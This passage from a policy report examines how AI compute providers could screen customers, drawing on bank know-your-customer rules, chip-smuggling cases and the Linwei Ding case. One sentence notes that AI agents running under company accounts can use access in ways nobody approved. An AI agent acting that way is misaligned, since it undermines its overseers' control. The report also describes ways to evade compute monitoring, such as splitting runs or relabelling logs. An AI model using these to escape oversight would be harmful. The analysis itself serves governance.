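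The developers also have staff abroad. Epoch's table lists London-based Google DeepMind as American, which is reasonable if the parent company determines nationality. Meta opened an AI research lab in Paris in 2015, and Microsoft opened a research lab in Beijing in 1998. If Microsoft rents a cluster in Virginia from an outside provider, a nationality check on the company would show an American customer whether the researcher logging in was in Beijing or Seattle.

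Foreign investment is less of a problem than it might seem. Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds shares in all four companies, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, invested in OpenAI in 2024. But a passive investor with one or two percent of a company is far from being a beneficial owner under the proposed IaaS rule. A rule that counted every foreign shareholder would treat almost every large listed company as partly foreign.

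Sometimes the developer is American but the compute provider is foreign. Nebius, which supplies Meta, is based in Amsterdam, and IREN, which supplies Microsoft, started in Sydney. A duty that applied only to American providers might miss some contracts like these, depending on which legal entity signs them and where the machines are.

### Foreign buyers with American companies

Unlike the known developers, the people a screening rule is meant to catch often aren't what they appear to be, and setting up an American company is cheap.

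In November 2025, the Justice Department announced charges against four people accused of exporting Nvidia chips to China. Prosecutors said two of them controlled Janford Realtor, a Tampa, Florida, company that had never taken part in a real-estate deal and served as a front for buying the chips. According to the indictment, the group got 400 Nvidia A100 chips into China between October 2024 and January 2025 and received almost $3.9 million from China to pay for the scheme.

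In a larger case the following month, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had already pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Investigators traced more than $50 million of the funding to China. In the same investigation, prosecutors charged the chief executive of a Virginia IT company owned by a Beijing firm.

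These cases all involve buying chips, which smugglers then have to get past customs. A front company that rented chips in an American data center could give its Chinese client remote access without shipping anything. The cases don't show how often that happens.

These cases do show where a check on ownership would fail. Asking about the ultimate parent can reveal Beijing's ownership of the Virginia company. But a provider that looked for Hao Global's owner would have found a man in Texas, because the foreign party was his customer. The source of the money was a better clue. Under the 2024 proposal, a provider would have had Hao Global's stated source of funds on file but no duty to check it.

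### A list of names or a test?

If Commerce wanted to exempt the known developers, it could list them by name or exempt any company that met certain conditions.

The January 2025 export rule came close to creating a list of exempt companies. A company from the United States or certain allied countries could apply once for Universal Validated End User status and then build data centers almost anywhere without applying again. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports that approved companies would have had to file reports and keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries. The government would therefore have examined each company before exempting it and kept some control over it afterwards. The November 2026 rule formally ended the program.

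A bare list is simpler but goes out of date faster. A list of only Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, which are just as well known and, unlike Google, depend almost entirely on outside providers. It would also leave out xAI, the developer of the largest publicly known training run. Even with those three added, officials would have to keep adding newcomers and removing companies that, like Inflection, are no longer large developers.

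A test could use stock-market listing, headquarters and size. Listing is the worst requirement of the three. Epoch's mid-2025 list has 26 American models, and 17 of them came from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Inflection, which were private companies when they trained those models. Requiring a listing would have excluded all four developers. Without a headquarters requirement, the test would also have let in Alibaba, which is very large and has shares on the New York Stock Exchange.

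The headquarters test excludes Alibaba, provided that it applies to the ultimate parent. Otherwise a Chinese company's subsidiary in Virginia would pass. Export rules already use the ultimate parent to decide which buyers are restricted. Under guidance that BIS (2026) issued in May, chips for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country need a license, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by buying through its office in Singapore.

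Hao Global would have passed a test based on where a company is headquartered, but failed one based on size. A front company can quickly rent an office and hire a lawyer, but years of audited accounts and billions of dollars in revenue are very hard to fake. A stock market listing is useful evidence because listed companies must publish audited accounts and disclose their large shareholders. A private developer could show a provider the same information in confidence.

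A size test would wrongly deny the exemption to some honest companies. A new American lab with 50 employees and a big cloud budget would fail it and have to prove its identity and ownership like everyone else. That seems acceptable, since wrongly refusing the exemption creates paperwork, while wrongly granting it could give a restricted buyer a large cluster. The test would also exempt supermarket chains and oil companies that train nothing large, which is harmless unless one of them suddenly rents 20,000 chips without being asked why.

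Either approach has trouble with companies that sublet compute. If an exempt company rents 10,000 chips and sublets half of them to an unknown customer, it still qualifies by name, headquarters and size. The exemption would have to cover only the compute the company uses itself, and someone would have to know how much that is.

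## How do banks treat customers everyone already knows?

American banks don't have to check the identity of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta when one of them opens an account, but they do have to monitor the account afterwards. These rules are the natural precedent for known AI developers because proposals to screen compute customers borrow from banking. The rules also cover exempt companies that act on somebody else's behalf, a problem that also arises when compute customers sublet.

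### Who has to prove their identity

The identity rule for banks goes back to the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. It is one of the regulations under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering, which the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) administers. Each bank must have a written customer identification program (CIP), and Commerce later proposed requiring the same of cloud companies.

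The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, a body of bank regulators, describes how banks must identify new customers in *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of its handbook for examiners. Before opening an account, a bank must get the customer's name, address and identification number, plus a date of birth if the customer is a person. It then verifies enough of this to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. For a company, it might look at the articles of incorporation or search a public database. The bank also needs a procedure for failed checks, including when to refuse or close an account and when to report the customer to the government.

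These rules apply only to a "customer", which the regulation defines as anyone who opens a new account, with four exceptions. The first three are federally regulated financial institutions and state-regulated banks; government bodies; and companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange, the American Stock Exchange or Nasdaq, apart from those on Nasdaq's tier for smaller companies. The fourth is people and companies that already have an account, provided that the bank reasonably believes it knows who they are. The Code of Federal Regulations still had this wording in February 2026.

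A bank can skip the identity check for an existing customer only if the customer has a current account. FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements* gives the example of a borrower who pays off a loan and takes out another a year later. The bank has to check that borrower again, but it can skip the check for a depositor who asks for a loan.

These exclusions seem to apply because another regulator, a stock exchange or the bank itself has already checked the customer. None of them depends on the customer being honest.

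### If Alphabet opened an account

If any of the four companies went to a bank it had never used, the bank could skip the identity check because all four trade on Nasdaq. This exclusion covers only the company, so a sensible bank would still want proof that the person opening the account works there.

Subsidiaries are more complicated. The identity rule takes its list of excluded companies from a regulation that excuses banks from reporting certain customers' large cash transactions. That regulation covers listed companies and any American subsidiary in which a listed company owns at least 51 percent, but the identity rule borrows the entry for listed companies and not the one for their subsidiaries. Read literally, it lets a bank skip the check on Alphabet but not on Google LLC, unless Google already has an account there. Google DeepMind's British company would not qualify under either regulation,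 because the entry for subsidiaries covers only those formed under American law. A cloud rule would also have to settle whether an exemption extends to subsidiaries, because the legal entity that signs a contract for chips may not be the listed company.

A bank can easily confirm that a company is listed on a stock exchange. For the cash exemption, the Code of Federal Regulations lets the bank rely on a newspaper's stock listings, an exchange's website or the Securities and Exchange Commission's database. For a subsidiary, the bank can rely on the parent's annual report. The bank files one form to claim the exemption, then confirms once a year that the customer still qualifies. A company that leaves the stock exchange automatically loses this status, as Twitter would have when Elon Musk took it private in 2022.

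Banks use a test, so nobody has to maintain a list of famous companies. A test based on stock exchange listing would wrongly leave out private AI developers, but that kind of mistake matters little in banking because a private company goes through one identity check, and after that the bank can treat it as an existing customer. A compute rule with the same fallback wouldn't need a very careful definition of a known developer, at least for the identity check.

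The exemption from cash reporting doesn't cover transactions that an exempt company carries out as an agent for the money's real owner. A cloud rule could likewise exclude chips that an exempt customer sublets, though this would be harder to enforce. A bank that has followed the exemption rules faces no penalty for a missed cash report unless it knowingly gave false information or had reason to believe the exemption didn't apply. A cloud provider that saw only a bill for 10,000 chips would rarely have such a reason.

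### Who owns the customer?

Banks also ask who owns a customer, and here too the large companies are exempt. FinCEN's *Guidance on Obtaining and Retaining Beneficial Ownership Information* (2010) directed these questions at legal entities that aren't publicly traded in the United States. FinCEN (2016) then explicitly required banks to identify and verify the beneficial owners of companies that open accounts, and gave them until May 2018 to comply. The exclusions include listed companies and their majority-owned American subsidiaries, so a bank doesn't have to identify the beneficial owners of Alphabet or Google LLC.

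Commerce's cloud proposal would have been stricter, since a provider would have had to ask even Meta who controls it.

A separate law, the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, required companies to report their owners directly to FinCEN. Congress exempted 23 kinds of organization, including listed companies and large operating companies, defined as those with a physical office in the United States, more than 20 full-time employees there and more than $5 million in American sales. These criteria are fairly similar to the headquarters-and-size test that might identify known developers, but they set a far lower bar for size.

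Court challenges disrupted enforcement of the law, and on March 26, 2025, FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted all American companies from reporting (BDO, *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Relieves U.S. Companies of Beneficial Ownership Reporting Obligations*, 2026). The final rule, which made that exemption permanent, took effect on August 14, 2026 (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, 2026). FinCEN will also delete the ownership information it had already collected about Americans (Treasury Department, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners.

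This change did not affect the four big companies, which were already exempt. It helped small companies, and the Treasury presented it as relief for millions of law-abiding business owners. But the smallest companies include shells such as Janford Realtor, the Florida front company in the chip-smuggling case. Janford would probably have had to name its owners under the original law, and a company like it no longer has to. Even under that law, smugglers might have lied about who owned their companies, and cloud companies would have had no access to FinCEN's database.

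The two exemptions rest on different reasoning. A listed company is exempt from questions about its owners because the answers are mostly public. Since 2025, a Delaware shell has been exempt from FinCEN's reporting requirement just because it is American, even though its owners may be unknown. The first exemption is much easier to accept for someone looking for hidden foreign actors. The Treasury's announcement lists no change to banks' separate duty, so a bank would still have to ask the shell about its owners.

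### What being well known doesn't excuse

In their guidance, regulators call the identity program "only one part" of a bank's compliance work. A bank that skips the identity check on Microsoft must still meet the Bank Secrecy Act's other requirements, with one notable exception.

Banks normally report every cash transaction above $10,000, but they can exempt listed companies and their American subsidiaries. A supermarket chain regularly deposits that much cash, and officials would learn very little from thousands of reports about it.

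Banks can exempt well-known companies like Google from cash reports as well as identity checks. The cash report is the closest thing in banking to an automatic report on every training run above a set number of operations. The comparison is imperfect, because a developer completes few frontier training runs and officials might learn a good deal from a report on each one. Still, anyone who wants automatic reports on Google's training runs has to argue for them on other grounds, because the banking precedent favors an exemption.

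The rules for suspicious transactions are different. A bank must file a suspicious activity report on a transaction of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that somebody arranged the transaction to evade the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for that customer. The last ground is the broadest, and it applies only when the bank has examined the facts and found no reasonable explanation.

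A bank generally has 30 days after detecting suspicious activity to file a report, or up to 60 if it hasn't identified a suspect. If the matter is urgent, it must also phone the authorities immediately. It can't tell the customer about the report. Under the regulation, these rules still apply to exempt customers. For example, a sharp rise in an exempt customer's cash transactions from one year to the next could require a report.

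Suppose a Microsoft account that normally pays office suppliers starts sending large round sums to a company formed three weeks ago. The bank knows who Microsoft is, but it still has to find out whether the payments have an innocent explanation, because an employee may be stealing from Microsoft or a hacker may have got into the account. A familiar customer is easier to monitor than a new one in this respect, because the bank has years of ordinary payments to compare with the strange ones.

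According to the FFIEC, a bank must still keep the same records of an exempt customer's funds transfers as it would for any other customer. Investigators can consult these records later, even though nobody sent the government a report at the time. The equivalent for compute would be a provider that logged Meta's chip-hours but sent the log to officials only when they had a reason to ask.

### When the suspect works for the bank

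Banks must also report suspected crimes by their own people. eCFR's *Suspicious Activity Report*, as it stood in August 2026, requires a national bank to report a suspected federal crime involving at least $5,000 if it can identify a suspect, or at least $25,000 if it can't. There is no minimum when the bank has a substantial basis for identifying one of its own directors, officers, employees or agents, so the rule covers even a teller suspected of stealing $50. FFIEC lists the same requirement in the rules of the other federal bank regulators.

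The bank's management must promptly tell the board about any report. If the suspect is a director or executive officer, the bank may not tell that person but must tell every director who isn't a suspect. The regulator can take action against the bank or people who work there for failing to file a report.

The rule covers suspected crimes, not breaches of a bank's internal policies, and a bank can report only the crimes it notices. But the rule applies even to well-known institutions, so JPMorgan Chase must tell the Treasury when it suspects a clerk of a crime.

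Sections 23A and 23B of the Federal Reserve Act also limit a bank's dealings with its affiliates, however well it knows them. Affiliates include the bank's parent company and the parent's other businesses. Under section 23A, loans to a single affiliate, together with certain other transactions such as buying its assets, can't exceed 10 percent of the bank's capital and surplus. The limit for all affiliates combined is 20 percent, and the loans need collateral. Section 23B requires terms at least as good for the bank as it would get from an unrelated company.

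Banks face limits on dealings with their parent companies because a parent could otherwise use the bank, with its insured deposits, as a cheap source of money. The limits have nothing to do with identity, since a bank knows its parent better than it knows any customer. The reason for the limits doesn't carry over to a cloud division that supplies chips to its own company's AI lab, because the division has no depositors to protect. But the requirement that a bank record and price dealings inside its corporate group as real transactions might carry over.

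### No examiner visits the cloud

Bank monitoring works partly because the government can check it. Every bank needs a charter, and examiners review how it assesses customers, finds suspicious activity and decides whether to report it. An American company needs no federal license to rent out chips in Virginia, and no examiner reviews how it decides which customers to trust. If Commerce copied only the identity exclusion for listed companies, a known developer would skip the identity check without facing the monitoring that banks still apply to excluded customers.

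Even supervised banks sometimes fail to monitor transactions. In 2024, TD Bank's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to Bank Secrecy Act crimes after leaving most of its transactions by value unmonitored for years. But TD eventually paid about $3 billion in penalties, and no regulator could impose a comparable penalty on a cloud company that ignored a customer's strange behavior.

Some of the bank exclusions also make sense only with licensing. A bank can skip the check on another regulated bank because the regulators already know that bank. It can also rely on another regulated institution's identity check of a shared customer, if that institution contracts to certify every year that it runs an anti-money-laundering program and will do the agreed checks. Two cloud companies could sign such a contract, but no regulator would make sure that either one did its checks properly.

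The law also protects banks from lawsuits over the suspicious activity they report, and it specifies when and where to report it. Cloud companies lack both the protection and the rules. A cloud provider that reported a customer's unusual training run might face a claim for breach of contract, and it would have no settled standard for what counts as unusual. A payment at least shows an amount, a sender and a recipient, while a provider may see only that 10,000 chips were busy for a month.

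A bank has some reason to assume that a listed company's deposits come from ordinary business, because auditors examine the company's cash and a regulator reads its accounts. A stock-market listing is weaker evidence about how a company uses compute, because no auditor checks what Alphabet, for example, trains on its chips.

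## What would it mean for a company to screen itself?

When a company trains a model on its own machines, it has to do any screening itself. For Google or Meta, that would mostly mean keeping usage records and letting an outsider see them. It would be pointless for a company to confirm its own identity, and refusing service would require one part of the company to overrule another. Several proposals since 2023 would cover in-house compute in some way, but they are clearer about who must keep records or file reports than about who would check them.

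### What is left of each job

Egan and Heim listed what a provider might have to do for a customer above the compute threshold. It would collect the customer's proof of incorporation, tax number, list of directors, and the nationalities and home addresses of its beneficial owners, and check them against government registries. It would also check whether the customer is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names organizations that need a license to receive American technology. If Google screened itself this way, its lawyers could finish in an afternoon, and the company would learn nothing new.

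A few items on the list would still be useful because they concern what happens on the machines. Egan and Heim suggest watching for log-ins from a country of concern, large flows of data to or from one, and usage that doesn't match the customer's stated purpose, such as training on chips rented to serve a finished model. Any of these could happen inside a company. Another of their warning signs, a request for far more compute than current leading models need, would be less useful at a frontier developer, because planning its next models normally involves such requests.

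Usage records are easier, since a company that trains models has to divide its chips among teams, and its finance department wants to know the cost. The resulting logs contain roughly what a cloud bill does, so the company can estimate operations from chip-hours as a provider would. Heim and colleagues add that an operator can refine the estimate with measurements such as instruction counts, traffic between chips and power draw.

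A company that screens itself can read the code and data for a training run, which an outside provider normally can't. It could therefore know far more about the run than any cloud provider would, but officials would have less reason to believe what it told them.

When the compute provider and the developer are separate companies, each has its own record of the transaction, and the developer will complain if it thinks the bill is too high. When they are the same company, there may be only one record, and nobody loses money if a manager relabels a training run as "infrastructure testing" or the system deletes its logs after 90 days to save space.

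Refusing service is the hardest part of screening to do in-house. A cloud provider that cuts off a customer loses revenue, but an infrastructure team that cuts off its own company's AI lab stops a project that the chief executive has probably approved. The heads of both groups may well report to that executive, and engineers who have the technical ability to cut off the lab may lose their jobs if they use it.

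Smaller refusals are more realistic. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could stop a single job or reduce a customer's compute while it investigates. Within a company, an infrastructure manager might be able to delay a run for two days even if she could never cancel it. They also suggest that a provider could withhold chips for a very large run until the developer proves it has notified the government. A company screening itself could make that proof a required field in its scheduling software, so that researchers would provide it as a routine step and nobody would have to confront them.

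### One training run, four suppliers

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips for 60 days. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and averages 40 percent of it, the run takes about 2.1 × 10^26 operations, which is above the 10^26 threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order. The run also takes 144 million chip-hours, worth $288 million at an assumed price of $2 each.

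| Where the run takes place | Who holds the record | Who could notice a problem | Who could refuse | Who has a reason not to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on chips rented from Amazon | Both companies | Amazon, from usage patterns; Anthropic's staff, from the work itself | Amazon | Amazon, which earns money from the run |
| Google, on its own chips | Google | Infrastructure staff and researchers | Google's management | Google's management, which wants the model |
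| Meta, in its own data center | Meta | Infrastructure staff and researchers | Meta's management | Meta's management, which wants the model |
| Meta, on chips rented from Nebius | Both companies | Nebius, from usage patterns; Meta's staff, from the work itself | Nebius | Nebius, which needs Meta's business |

Amazon could act as the kind of independent check on Anthropic that Google lacks, but Heim and colleagues doubt that close partners would police each other. They put Anthropic's ties to Amazon, and OpenAI's to Microsoft, in the same category as a company that supplies itself. They warn that all these cases involve "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both sides profit when AI development goes fast. Outright collusion between two large companies seems unlikely, since too many people would have to know about it. Amazon seems more likely to avoid asking an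 awkward question about a customer that has promised to pay it at least $110 billion.

Google could partly treat its own lab as a customer. Google Cloud already has staff who open accounts, meter usage and look for abuse, so the company could require Google DeepMind to hold an account and pay an internal price for chips. This would resemble the bank rule on recording and pricing dealings with affiliates. Google would then record the lab's usage in the same format as other customers' usage, and its accountants would have a reason to ask why a charge had doubled. Meta would have to build such a system just for its own lab.

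The Nebius row raises another problem because Meta can move work between rented machines and its own. If Meta ran the first 20 days on Nebius's chips and the other 40 in its own data center, Nebius would log about 6.9 × 10^25 operations and might never see a run above the threshold. To catch split runs, Heim and colleagues would look at the rate of use as well as the total. Nebius would notice 100,000 chips running at full capacity, but it couldn't know whether the run had ended after 20 days or moved elsewhere, and no other provider could inform it.

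There is a good argument for including in-house compute in any system that counts operations, because a developer with its own data center could otherwise keep part of every run out of the count. Outside providers would then have less complete records on that developer than on a company that rents all its compute, such as Anthropic.

### Which proposals reach in-house compute?

Egan and Heim suggested only that companies with enough compute to pass the threshold keep records of their own usage. They didn't expect the cost to be a serious objection, since these companies also have the most resources.

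Heim and colleagues counted a company's supply of compute to itself as compute provision. Their main reason for checking American developers was to test the training reports required by Biden's 2023 order against a provider's log. That makes sense for Anthropic, which gets its compute from other companies. When Google trains on its own chips, both the report and the log come from Google. Counting internal supply therefore closes a loophole but doesn't give officials a second source, and Heim and colleagues called for additional outside scrutiny in such cases.

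In *Governing AI*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2023), proposed that a new federal agency license highly capable models and impose obligations on the operators of the infrastructure where companies develop and deploy them. AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as the power grid, would run only in licensed data centers able to shut them down. These duties would apply to a facility whether or not its operator sells computing to others, so they would seem to cover Microsoft's own use of its data centers. Smith also wanted developers of designated powerful models to "know the cloud" they train on. A developer that owns its cloud already knows it, so any outside check would come from the license, which brings in an agency that can ask questions. Licensing would also favor companies that could afford to qualify, including Microsoft.

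In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed separate duties for hardware suppliers and developers. Their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), as archived by AGORA, places the hardware duty on entities that "sell or rent" large amounts of computing hardware for AI. These entities would vet their customers, particularly foreign ones, and report large acquisitions or usage to a federal overseer. Meta did not sell or rent compute, so this duty would not have covered its data centers. Google does rent out compute, but it is unclear whether it would also have had to report its own usage.

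The senators covered in-house training by placing duties on developers. Wherever their chips were, developers would have had to notify the overseer before starting a training run above 10^26 operations if the model was general-purpose or meant for certain dangerous fields, such as nuclear development. They would also have needed a license before release. The framework never became law, but its structure is sensible because it requires suppliers to know their customers and developers to account for themselves, without requiring any company to screen itself as a customer.

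### The California bill

The most detailed text is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. One of its provisions applied to anyone operating a large computing cluster. California Assembly committee staff described this part as "know your customer" requirements. Whenever a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

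- collect the customer's identity, contact details, source of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer meant to train a covered model
- repeat the checks each time the customer came back for that much compute
- log the IP addresses and times of access
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request
- be able to shut down the customer's training or models promptly.

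The bill defined 15 terms at the start, including "person" and "model weight", but not "customer". Its drafters pretty clearly meant outsiders, since an operator would have little need for its own research team's credit card number. On the natural reading, the provision wouldn't have applied to Google training Gemini or Meta training in its own data center.

The bill covered those companies as developers. A developer would have had to be able to shut down its own models and training, make senior staff responsible for compliance, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. These duties were heavier than the operator's, and so were some of the penalties. A cluster operator would have faced at most $50,000 for a first violation and $10 million for a related series. A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat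 to public safety would have faced up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute the first time and up to 30 percent after that. For the run in the example, those limits are about $29 million and $86 million.

In-house developers would have escaped the record-keeping duty. The operator's provision would not have required Meta to keep its own access times and IP addresses for seven years, although Nebius would have had to keep them for Meta. That looks like a side effect of the word "customer", and a sentence extending the duty to an operator's own use would have fixed it. The bill did allow a court to ignore the corporate boundaries between affiliates if they had unreasonably arranged them to avoid liability.

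The cluster definition also had a gap. It covered only clusters with a peak of at least 10^20 operations per second, which is exactly the peak of the 100,000 chips in the example. A customer who rented a separate cluster of 90,000 chips could have passed 10^26 operations in about 32 days, and the operator would have had no duty to ask who the customer was.

### What came after

Later proposals in the United States have mostly kept the developer's duties and dropped the operator's. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers whether they rent or own their chips, but has no version of the cluster provision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a plan in which a frontier developer asks Congress to write SB 53 and similar laws from New York and Illinois into federal law, then stop states from adding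 their own. The plan would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests frontier models.

By contrast, ControlAI, a campaign group that wants much stricter limits on AI, proposes a license for cloud providers and data centers that operate above 10^17 operations per second. The license would require them to track hardware and know their customers. Because it covers data centers as well as cloud providers, it would include Meta's. But only about 100 chips of the kind in the example reach 10^17, so the license would also include many university clusters. At any site with only one user, the hardware tracking would matter more than the customer checks.

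The 2026 remote-access rule didn't address in-house training, so it wouldn't apply to a known developer training models in its own American data centers.

### Regulating the company

If most of the useful duties fall on the developer anyway, a law could regulate developers directly, regardless of who supplies their chips. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They would regulate large developers as organizations, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. Their sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion (an illustrative figure) on advanced AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems.

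They make two main arguments that matter for self-screening. The first is that training compute has become a poor sign of what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at math and coding, and SB 1047 almost certainly wouldn't have covered it. The second is that training compute is hard to define. For example, it's unclear whether to count work that is repeated when a failed run restarts from a saved copy, or compute used to generate artificial training data. A company keeping its own log would decide these questions itself, and it would have an interest in staying below the threshold.

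They also argue that some dangers are not tied to any one model. Even a perfect log of chip-hours would not reveal these. For example, a developer might protect a valuable algorithm poorly, or quietly abolish the internal committee that was supposed to restrain it. It might also use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, where the risk depends partly on the other systems and staff involved.

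Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, because they keep changing their models and the systems around them. A shipped drug usually doesn't become more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. But a bank's products can quickly become risky if the bank starts behaving badly, so regulators watch the bank itself.

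Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) also recommends that the government select developers for review rather than individual models. Its reasoning is that a system's abilities now come from several models, the software around them and the compute that runs them.

Self-screening suits the known developers better than KYC does. Officials can find Google without help from a cloud provider, and Google's duties would be the same whether it used its own chips or somebody else's. But self-screening wouldn't catch customers who are hiding. A front company with a Chinese client won't declare that it spent a billion dollars on AI, and it may not need to spend that much, so providers would still have to screen for such companies.

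A rule for developers also leaves officials just as dependent on self-reports. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that the public relies on large developers for information about what their systems can do. They find this uncomfortable and expect it to last for the foreseeable future, even with strong regulation and many more independent auditors. Heim and colleagues also see this dependence but want to reduce it, because they think companies have growing incentives to obscure their results. The two positions are compatible, since a law aimed at companies could require outside inspection. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't commit to particular requirements, and much depends on which ones Congress or a state would choose.

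### Who could check the company's own account?

A company could start with a compliance unit that is separate from its AI lab, has access to everything, and can act while a run is still going on. Microsoft has had something like this for years. Smith reported in 2023 that nearly 350 people there worked on responsible AI and that a program for sensitive uses had reviewed about 600 cases since 2019. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft also monitors its most capable models for early signs of dangerous abilities and assesses them more deeply if any appear.

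A count of reviews doesn't show how often a reviewer stopped a project that senior management wanted. A reviewer's ability to do that would depend on who the unit's head reported to. Reporting to the board would help, and so would a way for employees to raise concerns without going through their managers. SB 1047 would have let employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, with the reports going every quarter to officers and directors they didn't implicate. It also would have protected employees who went to the attorney general. Heim and colleagues also suggest a whistleblower scheme for companies that supply their own compute.

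An outside auditor is more independent. SB 1047's auditor would have seen unredacted documents and assessed the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for compliance had any real power. That is the right question for self-screening because it addresses whether anyone could refuse. But the developer would have hired and presumably paid the auditor, and with one audit a year, the 60-day run in the example could start and finish between audits.

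*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) proposes that the government authorize and oversee private bodies that certify developers. Because certifiers would answer to the government, they would have a reason to care about its opinion as well as their clients'. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. That protection would probably tempt Google and Meta, which have a lot to lose in court. But developers might drift toward the most lenient certifier if several competed, and a developer with something to hide could stay out.

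Filing directly with a regulator removes the company's choice of auditor. Biden's 2023 order required companies to report to the government the existence and location of any computing cluster above 10^20 operations per second with fast enough connections between its machines. This would have included clusters a company used only for itself. The requirement ended when Trump revoked the order.

A filing is still a self-report, and companies may not bother with one if nobody checks. Egan and Heim point to the early history of the Bank Secrecy Act. From 1972 to 1985, regulators didn't enforce its reporting rules, and banks reported little. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reports rose sharply. Voluntary filings have even less enforcement behind them. In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission to the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, Microsoft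 describes its own risk program. The description is informative, but it isn't evidence that the program works.

For usage records, filing seems the best of the three, provided that officials make spot checks. The records are mainly numbers, which an inspector visiting a data center could compare with the logs on the machines or with the electricity bill, because 100,000 busy chips draw well over 100 megawatts. An auditor who can interview staff has a better chance of finding out whether the company would ever stop its own training run, because that depends on people and authority.

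CAISI's agreements are an example of outside access without a new law. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites the agreements on national-security testing that CAISI signed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These cover model testing, and an official who knows what a model can do may still not know how many chips trained it or what else was running at the time.

Heim and colleagues also mention remedies that go further. The government could license compute providers, make access to advanced chips conditional on good behavior, or use antitrust law against the partnerships with the strongest incentives to collude. Breaking up Google just to get a more reliable log of chip-hours would be far too drastic, but a government that separated clouds from AI labs for competition reasons would also get an independent log.

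The company that sells the chips is a cheaper source of independent evidence. Heim and colleagues discuss a registry of advanced chips, in which sellers would report each sale and transfer. Nvidia's sales figures, which Meta couldn't edit, would put an upper bound on how much training Meta could do on its Nvidia machines. To cover Google's TPUs, a registry would need figures from their manufacturers.

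## Would screening catch misuse by insiders?

Screening would catch very little misuse by insiders. An identity check can't help, because the insider already works for the customer or runs it. Usage records count chips, and the best-documented cases at AI companies involve copying files, sabotaging a colleague's work or breaking into other computers, which barely affect that count. Usage records are better at finding large diversions of compute. Letting outsiders see these records helps most when the people misusing the compute also control the company's own records.

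An insider here is someone with legitimate access who uses a company's compute, models or designs for a purpose the company hasn't authorized. This definition fits employees well but chief executives less well, because they can authorize almost anything. For them, the test has to be whether the board and the law would allow the use. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) aren't people, but they run under the company's accounts and can use its access in ways nobody approved.

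### The engineer who copied the designs

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential details of its AI supercomputers. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that he uploaded company files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023. They later put the total at more than 1,000 files, covering Google's TPUs and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer during this period, and that he founded a company in China in 2023. One of the company's documents described Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

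In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. On September 1, he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

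An identity check on Google would have confirmed the company's identity without revealing that Ding was copying documents. A check on Ding's cloud account wouldn't have helped much either, because Google was the provider and already knew who he was. He had also become a lawful permanent resident in 2021, which made him a "United States person" under the 2024 proposal, so a provider could have stopped after taking his basic details. Copying documents uses almost no compute, so neither Google nor an outsider could have detected it from Google's usage records, however long they watched.

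Ding's case also shows how an insider can falsify a company's records. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting his own company, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office. Usage records would have the same weakness if they relied on employees to say what their computing jobs were for.

Screening might have helped later. If Ding's Chinese company had tried to rent a large cluster from an American provider, an identity check could have revealed where the company was based. But that check would have been on an obscure foreign customer, and it would have worked just as well if Google had been exempt from screening.

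### The intern who allegedly spoiled the training

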